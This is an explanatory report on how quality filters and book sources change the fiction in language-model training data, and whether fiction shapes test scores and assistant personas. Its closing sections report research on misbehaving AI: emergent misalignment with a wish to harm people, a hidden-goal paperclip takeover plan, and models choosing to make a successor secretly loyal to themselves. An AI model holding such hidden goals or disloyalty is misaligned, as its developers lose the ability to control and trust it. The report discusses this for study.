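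The list must be only part of what Anthropic downloaded, since Writer Beware puts the pirated collections at millions of books. A listed book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identifier, and its author or publisher had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within set time limits. Self-published authors often skip registration, so the list probably under-represents their romances and fantasies. It does seem to include genre fiction, because the settlement's administrator collected authors' contact details from a science fiction writers' association, among other sources.

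The settlement pays an equal share for each work, about $3,000 before fees and costs, whether it is a novel or a law textbook. The amount reflects the legal risk of copying a book and does not measure how useful the book was for training.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files from the two libraries and any copies, "except scanned copies", according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*. Destroying the files does not remove what a model has already learned from them, but training future models on the same novels will require another source.

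Developers can choose fiction without a web filter by buying printed books, scanning them and converting the images to text. Almost any novel in print is available this way, including current bestsellers and prize-winners. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that Judge William Alsup had ruled earlier in the case that companies may train on legally purchased books. Developers can also license books from publishers, but their choice is then limited to the titles the publisher offers.

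### Public-domain books

Books that are out of copyright avoid these legal problems, but they are old. In the United States in 2026, they are mainly books published in 1930 or earlier.

The largest documented example is *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025), a release of 983,004 Harvard Library volumes that Google had scanned from 2006 onwards. The volumes contain 242 billion tokens, nearly ten times the size of Books3. The researchers found usable dates for about two-thirds of the full collection. Of those dates, 89% fell between 1820 and 1920, and more than half fell between 1880 and 1910.

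The amount of fiction is hard to determine because only 9.9% of the volumes had any label for genre or form. A classifier assigned 23.8% of the volumes to "Language and Literature", a library class that also covers grammars, criticism, poetry and plays. English accounts for about 106 billion tokens, so if the class has the same share of English text as of volumes, it contains about 25 billion English tokens. Fiction would be some part of that, perhaps comparable in size to the novels in Books3.

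*Common Corpus* (2025) includes 289,000 books from the French National Library and 140,000 English books from the Library of Congress. The French collection has about twice as many books, so a developer who used both collections in full could add more French fiction than English.

Replacing pirated books with these collections could leave the amount of fiction unchanged but make most of it a century older. The model would get more Victorian and Edwardian novels and almost none of the paranormal romance, epic fantasy or modern thrillers that filled BookCorpus. The mix might also shift toward literary fiction, because a university library probably kept serious novels more consistently than cheap serials. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the books include racism, sexism and colonial attitudes typical of their time. Contemporary genre fiction would then have to come from the web, where quality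 filters could remove it.

### How far books can offset a filter

Leading developers do not publish their full mixtures, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a filtered web corpus has 10 trillion tokens, of which 1.3% are Creative Writing, the share that Wettig and colleagues found after applying FineWeb-Edu's classifier. If all of it is counted as fiction for simplicity, the corpus has 130 billion tokens of fiction. At the unfiltered share of 1.9%, a corpus of the same size would have 190 billion, so the filter reduces the amount of fiction by 60 billion tokens.

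The developer then adds 100 billion tokens of books, one-third of them fiction. This is about 750,000 books of 100,000 words each, a large but realistic number given the collections above. Developers can also repeat books during training. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to four passes through the same text caused almost no loss of performance.

| Passes through the books | Fiction from books | Total fiction | Fiction's share of the corpus |
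|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 130 billion | 1.3% |
| 1 | 33 billion | 163 billion | 1.6% |
| 2 | 67 billion | 197 billion | 1.9% |
| 4 | 133 billion | 263 billion | 2.5% |

One pass over the books makes up just over half of the shortfall, and two passes make up slightly more than all of it, although the books are only 1% of the size of the web corpus. After four passes, half of the fiction comes from books, so the kind of fiction can change even more than the amount. That half is professionally edited and comes as long, continuous text if the books are recent novels, but is about a century old if they come from a collection like Harvard's.

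The choice of filter affects the amount of fiction more than the books do. With DCLM-fasttext, 5.4% of the same web corpus, or 540 billion tokens, would be Creative Writing. That is 410 billion more than with the educational filter, and about 12 times the fiction in one pass through the books.

### What developers disclose

Meta gave a separate figure for books in the training data for the first LLaMA but not for Llama 3. The Llama 3 report divides the data into about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Novels could count as general knowledge, but these figures don't show how many were included. Google disclosed even less about Gemma 2. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* notes that Google listed web documents among its sources and said it had chosen the mixture through experiments, but gave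 no exact proportions.

Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a mixture from a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, so the order of the merges gives some evidence of what the sample contained. *Data Mixture Inference* used this order to estimate that books made up 23.1% of the text used to train LLaMA's tokenizer, five times the share that Meta reported for the model. The researchers suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture from the model. If so, the estimate reveals little about what the model learned from. The method is even less useful for Llama 3, because Meta reused the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added only about 28,000 of its own.

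## Training experiments on fiction and test scores

Developers usually choose a filter by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing the models' scores on standard tests. These experiments help explain why educational filters became popular. They also provide most of the evidence on whether losing fiction makes a model less capable, although the standard tests don't include writing a story.

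### Two filters and nine tests

Wettig and colleagues trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters, each on 29 billion tokens from their 200-billion-token corpus. One model was trained on a random sample, one on the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored highest, and one on the pages that DCLM-fasttext scored highest. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

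| Test | What it asks about | Random sample | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 62.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 44.0 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 59.0 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| WinoGrande | Who or what a pronoun refers to | 56.1 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
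| PIQA | Practical physical tasks | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Social IQa | Motives and reactions in social situations | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| **Average** | | **51.6** | **54.2** | **55.1** |

All of the FineWeb-Edu model's gain comes from the four tests of exam and science knowledge. On the other five tests, it lost 2.3 points in total, while the DCLM-fasttext model gained 8.4. A developer who looks only at the average would miss that the educational filter made the model slightly worse at continuing an everyday scene and at answering questions about people's motives.

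The missing stories may have caused the lower scores, but so may other differences in what the filters kept. Stories are full of motives and everyday scenes, and DCLM-fasttext kept about four times as much Creative Writing as FineWeb-Edu's classifier did. It also kept more than three times as much text about Social Life and nearly three times as much from comment sections, and either could teach a model how people behave. The differences on Social IQa are only one to three points, with one model reported for each filter, so chance may explain part of them.

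### The best-scoring mixture has almost no fiction

Wettig and colleagues tuned the mixture of formats as well as topics. They trained 512 models, each with 50 million parameters, on random mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture. Chen and colleagues used a similar method for Olmo 3. Wettig and colleagues capped each format at 6.5 times its original share. The table shows the results for MMLU, HellaSwag and the two together.

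| Format | Original share | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 26.4% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |

A 30-billion-token corpus with the last mixture would contain about 90 million tokens of Creative Writing, compared with 1.6 billion in the DCLM-fasttext selection. Even the HellaSwag mixture halves the share of stories and poems, probably because of where the test's questions come from. HellaSwag takes its text from video captions and from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, according to *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English models. A mixture tuned for HellaSwag therefore contains more than five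 times as many tutorials as the original corpus.

Wettig and colleagues then combined the tuned mixture with each filter. The mixture set how much text to take from each category, and the filter's scores determined which pages to take. Adding the mixture raised the average score from 54.2 to 56.2 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 55.1 to 56.1 with DCLM-fasttext. The models with the highest averages in the study were therefore trained on almost no Creative Writing.

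The combined results also weaken the case that stories are needed for social and everyday reasoning. With the tuned mixture, the FineWeb-Edu model's score rose from 56.0 to 62.5 on HellaSwag and from 47.9 to 49.4 on Social IQa, although its training text had even less Creative Writing than before. The mixture had raised the share of Social Life from 1.3% to 5.1%, so ordinary pages about family and friends may have been enough to improve these scores. The DCLM-fasttext model's training text lost far more Creative Writing, and its score fell from 50.7 to 49.8 on Social IQa and from 58.8 to 57.6 on WinoGrande. Both drops are consistent with stories helping, but they are small.

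The 0.3% is a rough estimate. Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models. A model with 50 million parameters can probably learn little from a long plot, so the method may underestimate the benefit of stories to larger models.

### Mixture effects and page choice

A filter changes both the share of each category in a corpus and which pages each category contains. To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues copied the topic and format shares that each filter produced but filled each category with random pages.

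Copying FineWeb-Edu's category shares recovered 84% of the average gain, so most of the benefit came from having more science, history and reference articles, and little from picking better pages on those subjects. Copying DCLM-fasttext's shares recovered only 35%, so most of its benefit came from its choice of pages within each category.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier moved about 30 percentage points of the corpus from some formats to others. Creative Writing lost only 0.6 of those points, while product pages and personal blogs lost about 14, so the 84% does not show that removing fiction improved the scores. If the developer had left Creative Writing at 1.9% and taken the 0.6 points from product pages, the average score would probably have been almost the same. Fiction's share seems to have fallen as a by-product of selecting for informative text.

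For DCLM-fasttext, the choice of pages within Creative Writing could matter too. The stories and poems that the filter selected might have been more useful for training than the rest, or just more like the ones GPT-4 writes. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it replaced the pages in every category at once.

### Models trained on one type of text

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) took a more extreme approach and trained each model on a single register. Register is a linguist's term for a variety of text tied to a situation, such as a recipe, a sermon or a song lyric. A classifier had labelled the registers in a large web corpus. The researchers trained each 1.71-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and used the same nine tests as Wettig and colleagues. The table shows some of the average scores.

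| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| Random web text | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

The Narrative model, whose training category is mostly news rather than fiction, did well on Social IQa and WinoGrande but barely beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge. This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on stories about people. Myntti and colleagues describe the category as news and blogs, and news accounts for about 404 billion of its 545 billion tokens. Short stories and novel chapters presumably belong there too, but their share is unknown and probably small.

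The model trained on news alone scored 2.3 points below the Narrative model, so the quarter of the Narrative category that isn't news must have helped. The gain may have come from blogs, fiction or both. The Opinion model, trained on reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, also did well on Social IQa and WinoGrande. A model can apparently learn to answer the questions in these tests from people writing about their own lives and views, without invented characters.

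The Lyrical model, trained on song lyrics and poems, had the lowest average score and did worse than chance on ARC-Challenge. Only 20 billion tokens of this text were available, so training repeated each page about five times. Myntti and colleagues doubt that repetition caused the low scores, because the model was already doing badly before it had finished its first few passes through the data. They also point out that none of the nine tests measures the poetic ability one would expect such a model to have. The result is therefore good evidence that training on poems teaches a model little science, but it doesn't show whether such training improves the model's writing.

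Myntti and colleagues also tested combinations of registers, since few developers would train on only one. The best combination, made of instructions, descriptions and opinion, averaged 47.5%, about a point higher than a model trained on FineWeb. Replacing a fifth of that mixture with Narrative text lowered the average to 47.2% but greatly reduced the MMLU score. A developer who used MMLU alone would therefore have had good reason to leave Narrative out, despite its small effect on the average.

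### Books in the Pile

Experiments on books have more favourable results, at least when fiction and nonfiction are counted together. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on altered versions of C4 and the Pile. In one set of experiments, they removed one type of source at a time from the Pile, then trained each model further on question-answering tasks and tested it on them.

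Books and varied web pages were the most useful sources, often helping more than text on the same subject as the questions. Longpre and colleagues advise developers to collect more of both. The Pile's books include Books3 and self-published novels, so the text that helped included a good deal of fiction. But the experiment removed all the books together and tested only question answering, so it cannot show whether the novels or the nonfiction mattered more.

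In the same study, Longpre and colleagues scored each document for toxicity with a classifier that looks for profanity, insults, threats and sexual content. Books had the highest scores of any source in the Pile, and were also the longest and most readable documents. Removing high-scoring text made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at the question-answering tasks. A developer who applies such a safety filter to whole books may therefore lose some of the most useful text in the corpus, even without intending to remove fiction.

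### Adding novels to a Norwegian model

The most direct test of fiction comes from Norway, where the government wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors whose books are used to train language models. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) had access to nearly every book published in Norwegian, which the National Library had digitised. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web pages, out-of-copyright books and other openly available text. They then trained each of several copies on about 40 billion more tokens, using a different collection of copyrighted material for each.

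One collection contained 117,319 works of fiction totalling 5.3 billion words. Library records identified some as fiction, and a classifier with 98% accuracy labelled the rest. The table compares three of the resulting models with the original on nine groups of tests. Higher scores are better.

| Skill | Original model | With fiction | With nonfiction books | With newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
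| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
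| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| **Total** | **414.0** | **408.2** | **427.4** | **440.4** |

Fiction lowered the total score by 1.4%, while nonfiction books raised it by 3.2% and newspapers by 6.4%. A model trained on both kinds of book scored 427.3, almost exactly the same as the one trained on nonfiction alone. If the same holds in English, the benefit Longpre and colleagues found from books may have come mostly from nonfiction.

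The individual scores are less bad for fiction than the total. Fiction improved four of the nine skills, and it beat nonfiction on commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. More than half of the 19-point gap between fiction and nonfiction comes from the Norwegian language tests, which cover comma placement, grammar correction and idioms. Novelists often break punctuation rules that newspapers and textbooks follow, so a model trained on novels may have learned looser punctuation.

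Fiction also gave the highest score of any collection for variation and readability, 7.8% above the original model's. This score is the closest the study came to measuring prose. It reflects how repetitive a model's output is, how long its sentences are and how many long words it uses. It does not measure plot or character, and a model could raise its score just by imitating the short sentences of dialogue.

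Repetition may account for some of fiction's poor result. The fiction collection holds about 7 billion tokens, so the model went through it nearly six times, more than the four passes that earlier research found almost harmless. It went through the nonfiction only about two and a half times. de la Rosa and colleagues describe fiction as the only addition that lowered performance, but in their detailed scores the model trained on translated books also fell below the original, by 1.1%. The translated books were the only collection smaller than the fiction, which is consistent with repetition doing some of the harm. But many translated books are presumably novels, so fiction itself could explain both results.

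The way the models were trained also limits the comparison with web filters. A filter changes fiction's share of a mixed corpus by a few percentage points from the start of training, whereas these models trained only on fiction in the last stage, which could have made them forget what they had learned before. The experiments also didn't include a model that continued training on the original text for the same number of steps, so comparisons between the collections are more reliable than comparisons with the original model.

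The effect of copyrighted text also shrank when the model had already learned from a larger corpus. Adding copyrighted books, newspapers and some additional web text raised the total by 27.9 points when the model was trained from scratch, but by only 2.7 points when training started from Mistral 7B, a model trained mainly on English. The researchers suggest that more text of any kind brings diminishing returns, or that Mistral's training data already included similar material. Adding or removing a modest amount of fiction might make even less difference to the test scores of a much larger commercial model.

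De la Rosa and colleagues did not divide the novels by genre or literary reputation. They recommend testing genres such as fantasy and historical novels separately, and developing tests of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language.

### Filtering for good writing

Godey and colleagues at Inria, the French research institute, used a broader definition of quality when they built the Gaperon models, because they thought educational filters produced models too specialised in standard tests. They had Llama 3.1 70B rate 500,000 English and French web pages as low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. They then trained a small classifier to imitate these ratings and kept the top 10% of their English pages.

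These criteria could help or hurt fiction. A well-written story should score well on coherence and grammar, but the criteria in the prompt also include factual reliability and credible sources, which a story does not have. Godey and colleagues did not count the fiction that remained, so Gaperon is evidence about filtering for good prose in general, and its corpus may not be rich in stories.

The finished models did poorly on standard tests. One 8-billion-parameter version, Pepper, averaged 68.1 on six English tests, while the Allen Institute's slightly smaller OLMo 2 scored 77.7. Godey and colleagues then compared how well the models continued a text. They took 600 to 800 documents from each of four collections, cut each one short, had several models continue them, and used Llama 3.3 70B to rate the continuations and choose the best.

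In this comparison, Pepper beat models of similar size on French financial news and French book summaries. Llama also rated Pepper's continuations of scientific abstracts above those of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, even though Pepper had scored lower on tests of scientific knowledge. The fourth collection, TinyStories, consists of simple children's stories written by language models. It is the only fiction among the four, and Godey and colleagues do not single it out as one of Pepper's successes. The results therefore support a trade-off between test scores and fluent prose more strongly than one between test scores and storytelling.

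The filter may not be the main cause of either result. The training text also included FineWeb-Edu, code, academic papers and old books, and Godey and colleagues list several technical choices that may have lowered the scores. In their only controlled comparison, they trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the top 10% of pages from the group's own filter did better on five standard tests than the two trained on less strictly filtered pages. At that scale, filtering for general quality seems to have done little harm to test scores.

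A further experiment gives clearer evidence that test scores can rise while stories get worse. Godey and colleagues continued training the 8-billion-parameter model on text that included the tests' own questions and answers. The resulting model averaged 74.0 on the six English tests. As they raised the share of test material to half of the training text, Llama's ratings of the TinyStories continuations fell by about half a point out of five for coherence, style and originality, while its ratings for grammar hardly changed. No developer would openly train this way, but one who watched only the test scores would have missed the decline in the stories.

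### Tests that contain little fiction

These experiments are partly circular as evidence about fiction. Developers choose filters that raise test scores, so if the tests contain little fiction, its low measured value is due as much to the tests as to the stories. Wettig and colleagues make the general point that "data quality" depends on the choice of tasks.

According to Myntti and colleagues, Hugging Face picked the nine tests for FineWeb because even small models get stable scores on them that rise steadily during training. Multiple-choice questions meet these criteria, but story writing does not, because small models write bad stories whatever their training data, and judging stories is slow and subjective. Using small models to save compute therefore tends to leave out abilities that appear only in larger ones.

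LAMBADA, the test whose scores fell under heavy filtering in Gao's experiment, does use passages from novels, but they come from a collection of books that some developers also train on. Godey and colleagues left that collection out of their training data for copyright reasons and think this may explain part of their model's low score. A high score can therefore reflect either a better understanding of fiction or training on these particular books.

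The results for news show how much the choice of tests matters. Newspapers were among the best additions in the Norwegian study, where they greatly improved grammar and translation. But in Myntti and colleagues' study, the model trained only on news had one of the lowest scores. The experiments also differed in language and training method, but they would lead developers to opposite decisions about whether to collect news. Fiction's low scores could depend just as much on the tests.

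Filters chosen because they raise test scores may also favor text that resembles the tests. Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions, with their answers, among nearly 100,000 ordinary web pages and scored everything with four classifiers. DCLM-fasttext placed every hidden question from MMLU and from a set of school mathematics problems in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked many of them highly, while the Gaperon classifier did not. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages as ranked by DCLM-fasttext, any leaked question among them becomes about 20 times as common in the corpus. Part of a filter's advantage could therefore come from test questions the model has already seen, although the experiment does not show how much.

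The circularity does not always reduce the share of fiction. Li and colleagues also chose DCLM-fasttext for its test scores, and it nearly tripled the share of Creative Writing. When the tests contain little fiction, a developer has little reason to care how much of it a filter keeps, so the amount kept depends on what else the filter favours. Fiction is more likely to be lost when a developer optimises the mixture directly for test scores, because text that doesn't raise the scores is then replaced by text that does.

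None of these studies compared two models whose training text differed only in its share of fiction. Wettig and colleagues did measure how well each of their models predicted ordinary web text that they had set aside. Perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on a random sample, 14.0 for DCLM-fasttext and 14.7 for FineWeb-Edu, so both filters made ordinary web pages harder to predict. About 19 million of the billion tokens they set aside should be Creative Writing. Measuring perplexity on those pages alone would take less compute than training new models, and would show whether the filter that keeps more stories also produces a model that predicts them better.

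## Training experiments on voice and persona

The tests in the previous section scored answers to questions, so they provide little evidence about how a model talks or what character it presents. In the most direct experiment on this, Roland and So trained two small models that differed only in whether their training text included novels.

### Two models, one trained partly on novels

Both models were versions of BERT, which fills in missing words. One learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels from Smashwords, roughly the ratio Google used for the original BERT.

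Roland and So took 100,000 passages from Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen, hid one word at a time, and had each model guess it. The Wikipedia model was right 65% of the time and the mixed model 63%. But the mixed model did consistently better on about two dozen words, most of them typical of stories.

| Kind of word | Words the mixed model predicted better |
|---|---|
| Pronouns | you, your, he, him, she, her, herself, them |
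| Thought | know, want |
| Speech and questions | say, asks, what, how |
| Possibility | could, would, wouldn't |
| Unspecified things | anything, something, nothing |
| Degree | quite, really |

The list also has "eyes", forms of "get", and a few items with no obvious link to novels, such as "scorer" and the euro sign. But the first names "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which the mixed model did worst relative to the Wikipedia model.

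Roland and So argue that novels teach a model to keep track of a person through a text, because a pronoun only makes sense if earlier words establish who it refers to. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, which is that "you" and "she" are more common in novels than in an encyclopaedia, so the mixed model was trained on more examples of them.

The gap was much wider on passages from unseen novels, where the Wikipedia model got 54% correct and the mixed model got 66%. Roland and So estimate that training on novels reduced the model's uncertainty by about one bit per word, which is equivalent to roughly halving the number of equally likely words. Replacing a quarter of the Wikipedia text with novels therefore raised accuracy by 12 points on fiction and lowered it by 2 points on Wikipedia.

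Roland and So then looked at the passages where the novels had helped most, one from each of 50 authors. Every passage had at least two characters, and nearly all had both a man and a woman. Most came from a turning point in the story, such as a fight, a sex scene or the discovery of a clue. In one, from a romance by Christina Tetreault, a woman in a hospital bed sends her lover home to rest, and he clenches his jaw before giving in.

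They also had the models generate text by starting with a sentence and replacing randomly chosen words hundreds of times. The Wikipedia model wrote about elections, chart positions and the number of eggs in a nest. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what a character thought or did, as in "he wrapped his other arm around her and let the plane fly without thought". So about three-quarters of its output read like fiction, although novels made up only a quarter of its training words. These proportions are rough because the sample had only 50 sentences.

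This is good evidence that novels can change a model's default voice, but much weaker evidence about web filters. BERT is a small, old type of model, and neither version had any post-training, so there was no assistant persona to compare. Fiction also went from almost nothing to 25% of the text, a much larger difference than between the two filters that Wettig and colleagues compared, which left Creative Writing at 1.3% and 5.4%. Web corpora also contain other text that can teach a model words like "you" and "want", such as personal blogs and comment sections, which made up 31% of Wettig and colleagues' unfiltered corpus, more than 16 times as much as Creative Writing.

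### The persona selection model

A chatbot's manner comes partly from post-training, so a change in pretraining text alters that manner only if its effects last through post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how this could happen. To predict the next line of a story or forum thread, a model has to represent the speaker's aims, moods and habits. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate a great many real people, fictional characters, and real or imagined AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant. Marks and colleagues stress that others have proposed versions of this idea since at least 2022.

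In its strictest form, the hypothesis treats post-training as a kind of Bayesian updating. Each training example shifts the odds between possible characters A and B:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(reply | A) / P(reply | B)

The old odds come from pretraining. If the reply is one that A would be more likely to give, the odds move towards A.

When researchers trained a model to write insecure code that users had not asked for, it also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, a result known as emergent misalignment. A possible explanation is that a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training made the model more likely to play malicious characters in general. Training on the same replies did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because a helpful person would also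 write such code on request.

Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found that one pattern of internal activity strongly controlled emergent misalignment. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Another study found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like an assistant. This direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional humans.

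Other evidence comes from what models write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example in stories and essays about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded that goal.

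### Doubts about the hypothesis

Some model behaviour fits the hypothesis badly. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, a mistake that few knowledgeable people would make, and some contradict themselves within a single answer about simple arithmetic. Marks and colleagues explain these errors as failed imitations of a competent assistant. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the same explanation could cover almost any inhuman behaviour.

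A coin-flip experiment raises a different problem, because it showed that post-training had also changed how the model writes the user's words. The researchers wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads meant a harmless probability question, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. They cut the message off just before the user announced the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the hypothesis explains.

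The most common objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The forum post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that personas explain much of how current models behave, but calls the theory incomplete. Drafting several answers to a problem, comparing them and choosing the best has little to do with anyone's character, though a persona can still affect which answers a model drafts and which one it picks. The writer worries more that pretraining text has no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate beyond every character it had learned.

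A commenter on *The persona selection model*, a forum page about the same idea, says another possibility is that large amounts of reinforcement learning would distort the existing persona. Marks and colleagues agree that much more post-training could make models less like the characters in their pretraining text, but they did not notice the hypothesis becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training.

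### Would fewer novels change the assistant?

Even if the hypothesis is right, removing novels might not change a chatbot's persona. Suppose a filter removes so many stories that the odds of a patient character over a sarcastic one fall from 1:1 to 1:4. Post-training then uses replies that the patient character is 10% more likely to write than the sarcastic one. By the formula above, 100 such replies multiply the odds by 1.1^100, or about 14,000, which makes the filter's fourfold reduction negligible.

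The filter could still matter if the examples don't distinguish between two characters. Imagine two assistants who answer everyday questions identically but react differently to being shut down. A million everyday questions would leave the odds between them exactly where pretraining had set them. Under this hypothesis, then, a filter should have the most effect in situations that post-training does not cover. (Marks and colleagues think that the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, so this is only a rough guide.)

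The source of the assistant's character also matters. If the character mainly resembles helpful professionals, a model can learn it from nonfiction such as advice columns, tutorials and interviews. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours reference articles, so it might make a model more familiar with a teacher's voice even as it removes stories. A strict filter still leaves plenty of characters, since FineWeb-Edu probably contains many times as much creative writing as BookCorpus did.

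We found no study that trains matched models on text chosen by different quality filters and then compares their personas, though one may exist. A useful study would need at least three models with identical post-training. The first would train on text chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the second on text chosen by DCLM-fasttext, and the third on the DCLM-fasttext text with Creative Writing reduced to its share of the FineWeb-Edu text. Without the third model, any difference in persona between the first two could come from blogs, comments or reference articles rather than from Creative Writing.

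Two available tests vary the subject of the text instead. One, discussed below, compares models trained with and without pages about AI. In the other, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (*Experiences Build Characters*, 2026) continued training the base model Llama-3-8B on eleven collections, each built from sources of about 69 million tokens. One collection contained only Project Gutenberg books, and the others included legal opinions, medical papers and programming forums. Each model then took a multiple-choice personality test of about 1,000 items, which measures the "Big Five" traits on a scale from 1 to 5.

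| Trait | Original model | Gutenberg books | Gutenberg and Wikipedia | Range of the other nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 3.12 | 2.88 | 2.77–3.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 3.19 | 2.93 | 2.99–3.46 |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 2.91–3.16 |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 2.86–3.14 |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 | 3.06 | 2.82–3.15 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that different training texts give models distinct personalities. Their evidence that fiction does so is weak. The largest change after training on Gutenberg books was a drop of 0.39 in neuroticism, but models trained on technical forums and scientific papers dropped by 0.32, and the model trained on Gutenberg plus Wikipedia hardly changed. Extraversion fell in all eleven models, regardless of the training text.

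The scores may not reflect much of a personality. The original model's averages were between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44, which is close to the average of 3 and standard deviation of 1.41 expected from picking among five options at random. Base models often answer questionnaires poorly, and these models had no post-training to give them a consistent way of responding.

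### Removing and adding text about AI

Of all fiction, stories about AI probably have the best chance of influencing an assistant. Post-training teaches the assistant that it is an AI, and many of the AIs people wrote about before chatbots existed were fictional, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how text about AI affects a model's choices. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, the web corpus that Li, Fang and colleagues had filtered with DCLM-fasttext. Each model was then trained on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a last stage of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text.

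One model was trained on this text unchanged. For another, the researchers removed most pages about AI, using a blocklist that also covered evil machines in science fiction. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more models were trained on the original text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems faced a risky decision and behaved either badly or well. Language models wrote these documents in many forms, including news reports, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

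Tice and colleagues then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action, the one their developers would not want. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

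| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| The same kind of documents added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| The same kind of documents added only at the end | 1% | 1% |

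Text about AI clearly affected these choices. Random answers would give 50%, so 9% and 74% indicate a strong preference, while 45% and 51% are close to chance. The blocklist experiment is the most similar to web filtering because it removed text, which changed behavior by 14 to 18 points. But the blocklist removed news, essays and safety research along with science fiction, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of stories.

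Adding 500 million tokens at the end of training changed the base model's choices more than adding about 5.5 billion tokens of documents throughout. A quality filter mainly shapes the long first stage of training, so the most dramatic figures in the table may overstate its effect on behavior.

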